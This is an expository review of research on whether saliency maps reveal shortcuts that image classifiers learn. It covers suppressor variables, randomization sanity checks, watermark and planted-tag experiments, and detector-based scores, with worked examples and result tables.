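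One of those three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive Spanish images. They combined these with negative images from PadChest, an earlier collection from a single hospital. So even if a collection passes a test for sharpness and contrast, merging it with another can introduce a shortcut.

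## Highlighted regions the model did not learn to rely on

In the best-documented cases, researchers confirmed that the model relied on a suspicious cue by editing images or testing the model on other data. Without such a check, a highlight on a tag or a patch of snow has at least two other explanations. The region may carry no information about the label but help the model remove noise from a region that does. Or the saliency method may highlight regions that stand out visually, whatever the model has learned.

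### Cancelling out the weather

Suppose a fixed camera watches a stall, and a classifier has to report whether a white horse is standing in it. The classifier measures the brightness of the stall, $x_1$, and the brightness of a bare patch of wall, $x_2$, both relative to an average day. A horse makes the stall brighter. Sunshine does too, and it brightens the wall by the same amount. If $y$ is 1 for a horse and −1 for an empty stall, and $n$ is the effect of the weather, then

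$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

Let $n$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, so that the weather usually matters more than the horse. A classifier that looks only at the stall is then right about 69 per cent of the time, and one that looks only at the wall is right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the difference between the two measurements is always right:

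$$x_1 - x_2 = y + n - n = y.$$

The best rule therefore gives the wall a weight of −1, as large as the stall's, although the wall is equally bright with and without a horse. The wall is a suppressor. Here is what two saliency methods make of it on two days when the horse is in the stall:

| Day | Stall | Wall | Score | Gradient (stall, wall) | Gradient times input (stall, wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
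| Sunny ($n$ = 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1, −1 | 4, −3 |
| Dull ($n$ = −3) | −2 | −3 | 1 | 1, −1 | −2, 3 |

Both methods highlight the wall on both days. On the dull day, gradient times input gives a positive score to the wall and a negative score to the stall, including the horse.

The classifier does rely on the wall. If someone paints the wall 3 units darker, the score rises by 3 and the classifier reports a horse in an empty stall. A change in the weather, however, alters both measurements but not the score. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In any case, the classifier has learned no spurious correlation, because the training data contain no association between the wall and horses. A developer who saw the highlight and hid the wall would reduce the accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent.

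Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. If a classifier gives both sensors nonzero weights, one can infer only that at least one of them picks up the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

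The noise doesn't have to be identical in the two features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear rule when the noise is normally distributed, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$ between the two features:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. It can also be larger than the informative feature's weight and have the same sign, so neither the size nor the sign of the weight is enough to identify the suppressor. In a second example from the 2013 paper, the noise has a covariance of −0.30 and its variance in the second channel is 0.15, so the formula gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The second channel is practically uncorrelated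 with the label (0.04), while the first has a correlation of 0.83. Combining the two channels raises the correlation to 0.92.

### A criterion based on the data

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes features that influence the model's output from features statistically associated with the label. Here, both the stall and the wall influence the output, but only the stall is associated with the label. The paper proposes that a saliency method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This proposal became the statistical association property.

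Most popular methods violate this criterion. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that also violate it. The observational version of the Shapley value does too. Revealing the wall alone doesn't change the prediction, but revealing it after the stall makes the prediction certain, so the wall gets a share of the credit.

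As in the earlier example of age and blood pressure, deletion tests don't expose the problem. In the stall example, setting the wall's weight to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 4, the variance of the noise. Shuffling the wall's values between photographs raises it to 8. Wilming and colleagues derive general formulas for both tests and find that both assign importance to the suppressor.

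The 2013 paper offers a remedy for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j,\, f(x)\big).$$

The classifier's output is $y$, so the stall gets a score of 1 and the wall, whose brightness depends only on the weather, gets 0. The calculation needs the data as well as the model, because you can't tell from the weights alone that the two measurements share their noise. Neuroscientists use this transformation to trace a decoder's output back to areas of the brain, as in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*. Later methods, such as PatternLocal, extend it to nonlinear models.

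A map that gives the wall a score of 0 shows where the information about the horse is, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether it is safe to repaint the stable. The criterion also fails when patches are informative only in combination. Suppose each of two patches is black or white equally often, and an image belongs to one class if the patches have the same colour and to another if they differ. Neither patch by itself is associated with the class, so the criterion forbids highlighting either of them, although together they determine the label.

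Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated images from a known pattern of informative pixels, an overlapping pattern of distracting ones and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on these images, and most of the saliency methods they tested could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the animal could act as suppressors in photographs. A translucent watermark could too, if it lies across the animals and is equally common in every class, because a network can classify more accurately by learning what the watermark looks like and subtracting it.

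### Scrambling the network

When a saliency map highlights a suppressor, it at least reflects something in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They had noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data.

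In their first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from top to bottom, and compared the map at each stage with the original. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced, it can't be evidence of what the network learned. In their second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

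The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. This method computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on Inception V3, the outline of a bird remained visible even after many layers were randomized, and the maps stayed similar to the originals in absolute value. But the signs of the values changed, so the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

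The outline remains visible because these methods multiply gradients by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is. Random gradients add noise only within the digit, so its shape is preserved.

Convolution can also produce edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one filter with nine weights over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel $p$ is

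$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}.$$

Here $d$ runs over the nine steps from the pixel to itself and its eight neighbours, $w_d$ is the filter's weight for that step, and $a$ is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. Along the edge of a roof, some values are 1 and others 0, so the scores change there and the roof appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

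### What the scrambling tests can't settle

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good map should depend on the model's weights but object to ranking methods by these tests. Binder helped to develop LRP, which does poorly in them. One objection is that noise does very well. A common measure of similarity compares small patches of two maps, and its value depends on their covariance. For patches that are unrelated, the expected value is at most about

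$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches and $C_2$ is a small constant. This is close to zero, so a method that returned random dots would appear extremely sensitive to the model.

They also point out that scrambling the weights from the top layer down doesn't change the lower layers. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are random or not, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, scrambling one layer may hardly alter the class scores, and then the map should hardly change either.

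The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods. When Binder and colleagues replaced highlighted patches with blurred ones and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. But a map can also score well on such tests by highlighting suppressors, so the results don't establish which methods are right.

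Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Maps from the plain gradient and from guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network, so even guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to scrambling. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero when only the last layer was scrambled.

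Researchers have since applied the tests to other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) uses both on programs that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles its own model, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The change doesn't justify that conclusion, because a map of random dots would have changed a great deal too. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that a method is reliable, while failing them is a good reason to distrust it, as long as the scrambling really changed the model's output.

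A scrambled network also lacks everything the trained one learned. Someone who suspects a watermark needs a map that differs between two well-trained networks when only one of them has learned to associate the watermark with the label.

### One watermark, three training sets

Clark and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection. In the first, a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with lettering) appeared at the top of 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

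The first group of networks had learned the association, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the images in each class had an AUC of 0.89 on every test set.

The researchers then computed maps for 1,440 test photographs, once with the watermark and once without. They tried five methods:

- Integrated Gradients.
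- Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients.
- LRP-ε, the basic rule with a stabiliser.
- LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.
- Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation.

For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels in the image, using absolute values. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24 per cent of the total importance.

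The table gives the ratios for photographs with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two columns give the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

| Method | Trained on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained on half of each | Trained without watermarks | Explained by presence of watermark | Explained by 80/20 or half-and-half training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
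| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54 | 3 |

Importance on the watermark was about twice the image average in all three groups, and highest in the networks that had never seen a watermark in training. On the same photographs without the watermark, the ratio for that area was close to 1. The presence of the watermark in the picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent, although the small difference was in the expected direction for all five methods.

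For comparison, Clark and colleagues applied an edge filter that uses no network and subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. Its ratio was 1.7. They also used the photograph itself as a saliency map, treating brightness as importance, and obtained a ratio of 1.4.

Someone who sees a bright watermark in one of these maps therefore can't tell which dataset the network was trained on. The researchers consider several explanations, including that the maps respond to suppressors or to anything new, and conclude that visual salience explains the results best.

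### Bright pixels and large numbers

A watermark stands out by its edges and its brightness. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 0 meant the lightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same to a viewer, the edge filter gave the same result, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

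The reversal probably occurs because gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which depends on the coding. For example, a pale pixel with a value of 0.9 and a gradient of $g$ scores $0.9g$. With reversed coding its value is 0.1, and a network that computes the same function has a gradient of $-g$ there, so the score is $-0.1g$. The score's magnitude falls by eight ninths, although neither the picture nor the network's behaviour has changed. The baseline also changes, even though it is still set to zero, because an image of zeros is black in one coding and white in the other.

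A second experiment altered the whole picture instead of one area. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, the researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, and in a third they made no such changes. Networks trained on the first set relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

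Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, regardless of the network's training set. A map that reflected the learned association should have given lightness more importance in both, since dark meant "animal" and light meant "vehicle". Only Deconvolution roughly did so, giving lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of photograph, and only in the networks for which lightness had been informative.

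### How far the result reaches

What the networks had seen in training affected the maps, which doesn't quite fit Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". The photographs, and so the visual salience, were identical for all three groups of networks, yet the ratio for LRP-αβ was 1.7 in one group and 3.0 in another. For Deconvolution, the difference between those two groups' training sets explained 33 per cent of the variation. But the effect was of little use for detecting a spurious cue, because the brightest watermarks appeared in the maps of networks that had never had a chance to learn such a cue.

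Some of those highlights may have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.85 with the 80/20 imbalance. The watermark evidently changed their outputs, perhaps because it covered part of the animal or resembled a feature the networks had learned to use. A map that highlights the watermark may describe that effect correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the watermark was associated with a class in the training data. Clark and colleagues report the AUC and the importance of the watermark but not how much adding it changed each output, so we can't tell from their results which highlights were faithful.

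The cue was also fairly weak. A watermark that appears on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats multiplies the odds of "dog" by 4, compared with 200 for the copyright tag in the invented collection of horse photographs described earlier. A rule based only on the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80, so the networks could still improve their predictions by using the animals, and their AUC on photographs without watermarks was 0.86. Even a perfect map might therefore show only a moderate difference between the first two groups. This objection is weaker for the lightness experiment, where the networks relied on the cue much more and most of the maps still followed the brightness of the picture.

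Ignoring the signs may have hidden a real difference. The watermark should count towards "dog" in the first group of networks and have no consistent direction in the second, but averaging absolute values discards direction. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that the signs of Integrated Gradients changed under scrambling even when the absolute values looked much the same, so a signed comparison would have been worth making. That comparison would not help users of software that displays only absolute values.

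LRP-αβ separated the first two groups somewhat better than the other methods did. Adding the watermark raised its ratio by about 40 per cent more in networks that had learned the association than in those trained with the watermark on half of each class. For Integrated Gradients, the difference was about 14 per cent. These figures are averages over many photographs and networks. In a single map, variation between pictures hides the difference, and an auditor rarely has a second network to compare with.

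Three of the five methods, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, come close to multiplying a gradient by the pixel's value when the baseline is black, and their results in the table are nearly the same. The study didn't include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion, which don't multiply by the pixel's value. It used default settings and small networks with three convolutional layers. Larger networks and vision transformers may behave differently. In the experiments with digits and shapes, some maps did follow what the network had learned when one object completely determined the label.

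Clark and colleagues showed that, for the methods and settings they tested, a bright watermark in a single saliency map is very weak evidence that the model learned a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues had already studied the related problem of false alarms in 2022 by measuring how maps behave on models without a spurious cue.

### The horse tag again

Clark and colleagues present their study as a test of the best-known success of saliency maps, finding the copyright tag on horse photographs. The tag is small, sharp and conspicuous, so a method that favours such marks might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not relied on it. They ask researchers to re-examine earlier successes in which the spurious cue was also the most striking part of the picture.

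The finding that the classifier relied on the tag still holds, because it also rests on edited images. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answers changed accordingly, which visual salience in the maps can't explain. The 2026 study undermines only the claim that the map alone would have been enough to establish this.

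The two studies are also less comparable than Clark and colleagues suggest. The map with the highlighted tag came from a Fisher vector classifier that covered 20 classes, whereas they describe the original as a horse-versus-car task and their own networks as similar to those in it. The original study's neural network was tested on the same photograph, and its LRP map highlighted the horse and rider. The tag was equally conspicuous in both cases, so salience alone would not predict this difference, though the rules for applying LRP differ between the two classifiers.

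The network's spurious cue was the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue, so an edge filter would find almost nothing there. The researchers missed the cue when they inspected the maps by eye, and noticed it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. When they changed how the software padded the pictures, the network's output for "aeroplane" changed strongly.

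## Learned cues that the map does not show

The aeroplane padding case shows that a model may rely on a spurious cue even when its saliency map looks normal. The cue may be missing from the photograph the auditor happens to inspect. It may fill the whole picture, or lie on the animal itself, where a highlight looks reasonable. People may also be unable to see the cue even when the map marks the right pixels.

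### When the cue is not in the picture

An auditor can easily miss a rare cue. In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, about 110 have a copyright tag. An auditor who computes maps for 20 photographs chosen at random has an 80 per cent chance of picking none with a tag. If the 20 are chosen only from photographs of horses, the chance drops to about 1 per cent, but a real collection has many classes, and the auditor doesn't know which of them has a problem.

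In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square added to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. They left the test pictures unaltered, and the network often mistook sheep for cows because the red square was missing. They computed a Grad-CAM map for one of these errors, and it mainly highlighted the sheep.

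Simple arithmetic shows how such a map can be correct and still hide the cause of the error. Suppose the two scores are

$$S_{\text{sheep}} = \text{animal} + 3 \times \text{patch}, \qquad S_{\text{cow}} = 2 \times \text{animal}.$$

A sheep with the patch scores 4 for "sheep" and 2 for "cow". Without the patch, it scores 1 for "sheep" and 2 for "cow", so the classifier labels it "cow". With any method, a map of the "cow" score highlights only the animal because that score doesn't depend on the patch. The plain gradient can highlight an empty corner, but it would reveal the patch only if the auditor mapped the "sheep" score or the difference between the two scores.

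Bacha and George found the patch by tracing the error back to the training pictures. They compared how the network's error on a training picture and its error on the test picture change with the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{test}}\big).$$

A small training step on the first picture would also reduce the error on the second if $S$ is close to 1, and would increase it if $S$ is negative. They then took the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture to get a saliency map of that picture instead of the test picture. The most influential training pictures for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square more than the animal.

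That is one illustrated example, and the researchers don't report how often the method succeeded on sheep. They also ran a larger experiment with small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of training dogs with a patch from 0 to 100 per cent. As the share rose, the network more often mistook ships with a patch for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the most harmful training pictures fell inside the patch. But the researchers had pasted the patch onto the test ships themselves, so they already knew what the cue was. The method also requires access to the training data.

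Saliency maps sometimes reveal a learned cue even when the test picture doesn't contain it. In Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, one network learned to tell cats from dogs using a collection in which every cat picture had a watermark. Its gradient maps generally highlighted the corner where the watermark would be, even in pictures without one, although less precisely. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the plain saliency map. With the square present, the figures were 100 and 96 per cent.

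The Grad-CAM figure is surprising because, in the toy model of the horse classifier, the tag's feature map is empty when the tag is absent. A real network may also have feature maps that respond to an unmarked corner, which could explain the difference. The single sheep map is therefore not enough to determine how often Grad-CAM misses an absent cue.

The watermark was harder to find when it appeared less consistently. Google PAIR also trained a network on a collection in which only half of the cat pictures had a watermark. The network misclassified many cats without watermarks as dogs, but very few of the maps for these errors highlighted the corner. Google PAIR warns that poor training, rather than the missing watermark, may have caused some of the errors, in which case the corner should not be highlighted. Even so, an auditor who looked only at these maps would have had little reason to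 suspect the watermark.

### Cues that lie on the object or fill the picture

Another network in the same demonstration relied on the animal's colour. Its maps seemed to highlight the face and body, as a person would expect, and Google PAIR suggests that such maps could do more harm than good by persuading people that the network uses sensible features. The maps may well have marked the right place, since the colour is on the animal, but they don't show that the network responds to colour rather than the shape of the face. Scoring the maps against an outline of the animal wouldn't help either, because a network that uses colour and one that uses shape could both get a perfect score.

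Occlusion can also miss a cue that covers a large area. When Google PAIR covered the watermark with one large box, the prediction changed. With smaller boxes, the corner no longer stood out, because each box left the rest of the watermark visible. Suppose a watermark is four boxes in size, and the network adds 3 points to the "cat" score if it finds any part of it. Hiding any one of the four parts doesn't change the score, but hiding all four lowers it by 3. A colour cast or a blur can repeat the same information across the whole picture, so covering one small region may hardly change the score.

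A saliency map can highlight the object even when the surroundings influence the prediction. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sofa in a lakeside scene. ResNet-50's prediction followed the surroundings, but the Grad-CAM map for its top prediction highlighted the sofa.

One possible explanation is that a cell in the last feature maps receives information from a much larger area of the picture than the square it covers on the map. For example, the neuron in the sofa's cell might get 1 point from the sofa and 3 from the water around it. Grad-CAM uses only the cell's total activity of 4 and places all of it on the sofa. A method that traces the signal back to the pixels, such as LRP, could assign 3 of the 4 points to the water.

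Adhikari and colleagues then measured the effect of context on 3,602 of the photographs with exchanged backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues had made. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the networks:

| Background | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| From another picture of the same class | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| From a random class | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| From the next class in the list | 82.1 | 82.5 |
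| Black | 88.1 | 84.9 |

Both networks did worse with a background from the wrong class than with one from the right class. Degrading the original background with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or coarse pixels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.5 points on average.

To see whether maps reflected this dependence, the researchers calculated the share of importance outside the object's outline:

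$$V_C = \frac{\text{total importance outside the outline}}{\text{total importance in the picture}}.$$

For pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the share of saliency on the context hardly changed when the background was changed. Adhikari and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods struggle to recognise irrelevant context. But the comparison leaves out the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong because of the new background, so it is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. In the misclassified pictures, the share on the context was about 20 per cent higher.

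The share was also hard to interpret on its own, since more than 30 per cent of the importance fell outside the object even when the background was plain black. The researchers relate this to suppressors, but coarse maps also spill over the outline, and a network needs the edge of an object to recognise its shape. When they compared two versions of ResNet-50, the maps agreed with the accuracy figures. The version trained on the smaller, nine-class collection lost 14.9 points of accuracy on average when the background changed, and its maps put over 60 per cent of their importance on the context. The other version lost 10.0 points, and its maps put under 40 per cent there. Averages over thousands of pictures can therefore show a difference in reliance on the context that is not visible in the map of the sofa.

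### Planted tags, stripes and blur

The broadest measurements of missed cues come from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who has to check a network for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether maps would help her, they planted cues in three collections:

- X-rays of children's hands, 12,282 of them for training, sorted into five stages from infancy to after puberty.
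- Knee X-rays, 5,778 for training, sorted into five grades of arthritis.
- Photographs of ten breeds of dog.

The researchers added a cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children just before puberty. The researchers used a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and trained five networks for each condition.

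The researchers checked each network's spurious score before looking at any maps. This score is the share of answers that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added. The networks that counted as relying on a cue scored above 0.85, and the normal ones scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The threshold matters most for the blur, because if a map fails to show the blur in a network that scored above 0.85, the reason can't be that the network never learned it.

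The researchers then compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They made four comparisons:

| Comparison | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Relying network, picture with the cue | A map that marks only the cue |
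| Unknown cue | Relying network, picture without the cue | Normal network, same picture |
| False alarm | Normal network, picture with the cue | Relying network, same picture |
| False alarm against the cue | Normal network, picture with the cue | A map that marks only the cue |

A high value is good news only in the known-cue comparison. In the unknown-cue comparison, it means that the relying network's maps look normal. In the other two, it means that a normal network's maps look as though the network relied on the cue. These are the results for the tag:

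| Pictures | Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands | False alarm against the cue | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Unknown cue | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
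| Knees | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knees | False alarm against the cue | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | False alarm against the cue | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When the tag was in the picture, all four methods found it to some extent, and the results for the stripes were similar. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to use pictures that contain it and compute the maps for the class it is associated with.

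But the maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of a network that ignored the tag looked more like the tag alone (0.76) than the map of a network that relied on it did (0.71). On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.48 for normal networks and 0.49 for those that relied on the tag. The difference was clearer on the hand images, especially for Integrated Gradients (0.46 for normal networks and 0.67 for those that relied on the tag). A highlighted tag therefore only weakly confirms a suspicion that the network relies on it, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

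Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for the known tag, but its maps were the most alike in nearly every other comparison. This is the method whose maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network, so it probably scored well largely because the tag has sharp edges.

The blur was much harder to find. For networks that relied on it, the similarity between their maps and a map marking only the blurred background was 0.13 to 0.21 on the hands, 0.13 to 0.31 on the knees and 0.29 to 0.35 on the dogs. Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested saliency methods with visible and invisible planted cues and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, also found the methods ineffective for the invisible ones.

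Two details weaken the blur result. First, part of the gap between tag and blur may come from the size of the cue. The reference map for a small tag is almost entirely dark, so any map with a few bright spots will resemble it fairly well. The reference map for a blurred background is bright over a large area, which a sparse map can't match even if its bright spots are in the right places. Second, the paper's appendix contains another set of figures for blurred hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 under a label the paper doesn't define. For the tag, the figures under this label are close to those for the known-cue comparison, which suggests that they measure the same thing. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets disagree so much about the blur.

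Other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines with a set of example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. Its scores for the bones that radiologists look at did not reveal that the network relied on a tag. Ranking the training pictures by their influence exposed a cue only when the researchers started from a test picture that contained it. In Bacha and George's sheep example, however, the ranking exposed the red square even though the picture they started from did not contain it.

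### What the comparison for unknown cues measures

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a cue the user doesn't already suspect, but their figures support this less clearly than their summary suggests. In the unknown-cue comparison, a high value would mean that a network that relies on the cue produces normal-looking maps on ordinary pictures. The values were 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. With those three methods, the maps of the two kinds of network differed even though the pictures didn't contain the tag.

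The difference is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ. Networks trained from different random starting points can produce different maps even if neither has learned a spurious cue. A similarity of 0.37 would not suggest a spurious cue if two normal networks typically had a similarity of 0.4, but it would be a clear warning if they typically had 0.8.

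The engineer also has only one network, so she would see a single map of a hand, perhaps with scattered highlights on the wrist and fingers, and have no map from a normal network to compare it with. If she had a normal network, she could use that one instead. The conclusion is therefore plausible for the situation the researchers describe, but because she has no comparison, not because the maps are similar. It also agrees with their user study, in which participants who didn't know about the cue failed to conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the methods.

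The researchers add that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to give a warning when the cue is absent, because the false-alarm values are typically higher than the unknown-cue values. But the two sets of values come from different pictures. Two maps of an X-ray with a conspicuous tag both show a bright tag, which makes them more alike regardless of what the networks have learned. For guided backpropagation on the hands, the false-alarm value is lower than the unknown-cue value (0.68 and 0.75).

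### Signals that a program can find

If saliency maps differ between networks that rely on a planted cue and networks that don't, a program might learn to tell them apart. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a program on Integrated Gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind to identify which kind had produced each map. They tested the program on maps that the remaining 60 networks produced for new pictures. The explainer divergence score is the program's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

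Using many networks of each kind addresses the problem of random starting points, because a detector that had only learned quirks of individual networks would fail on new ones.

The pictures came from two artificial collections, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The cues were a small square, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole picture. The last column of the table covers only pictures that gave the detector no obvious clue, because they didn't contain the cue and belonged to classes that the cue had never marked in training:

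| Collection | Cue | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy without the cue, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 80% | 59% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83% | 69% |
| dSprites | Noise | 72% | 61% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The researchers also drew artificial, ideal maps that highlighted the stripe, or the place where it would be, whenever the stripe mattered, and the shape otherwise. For the pictures in the last column, these maps were the same for both kinds of network, and the detector got only 49 per cent right. It did better on real maps, so they must contain some other trace of the difference between the networks. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would find no obvious sign of it in the 3dshapes maps, though they didn't test this with users.

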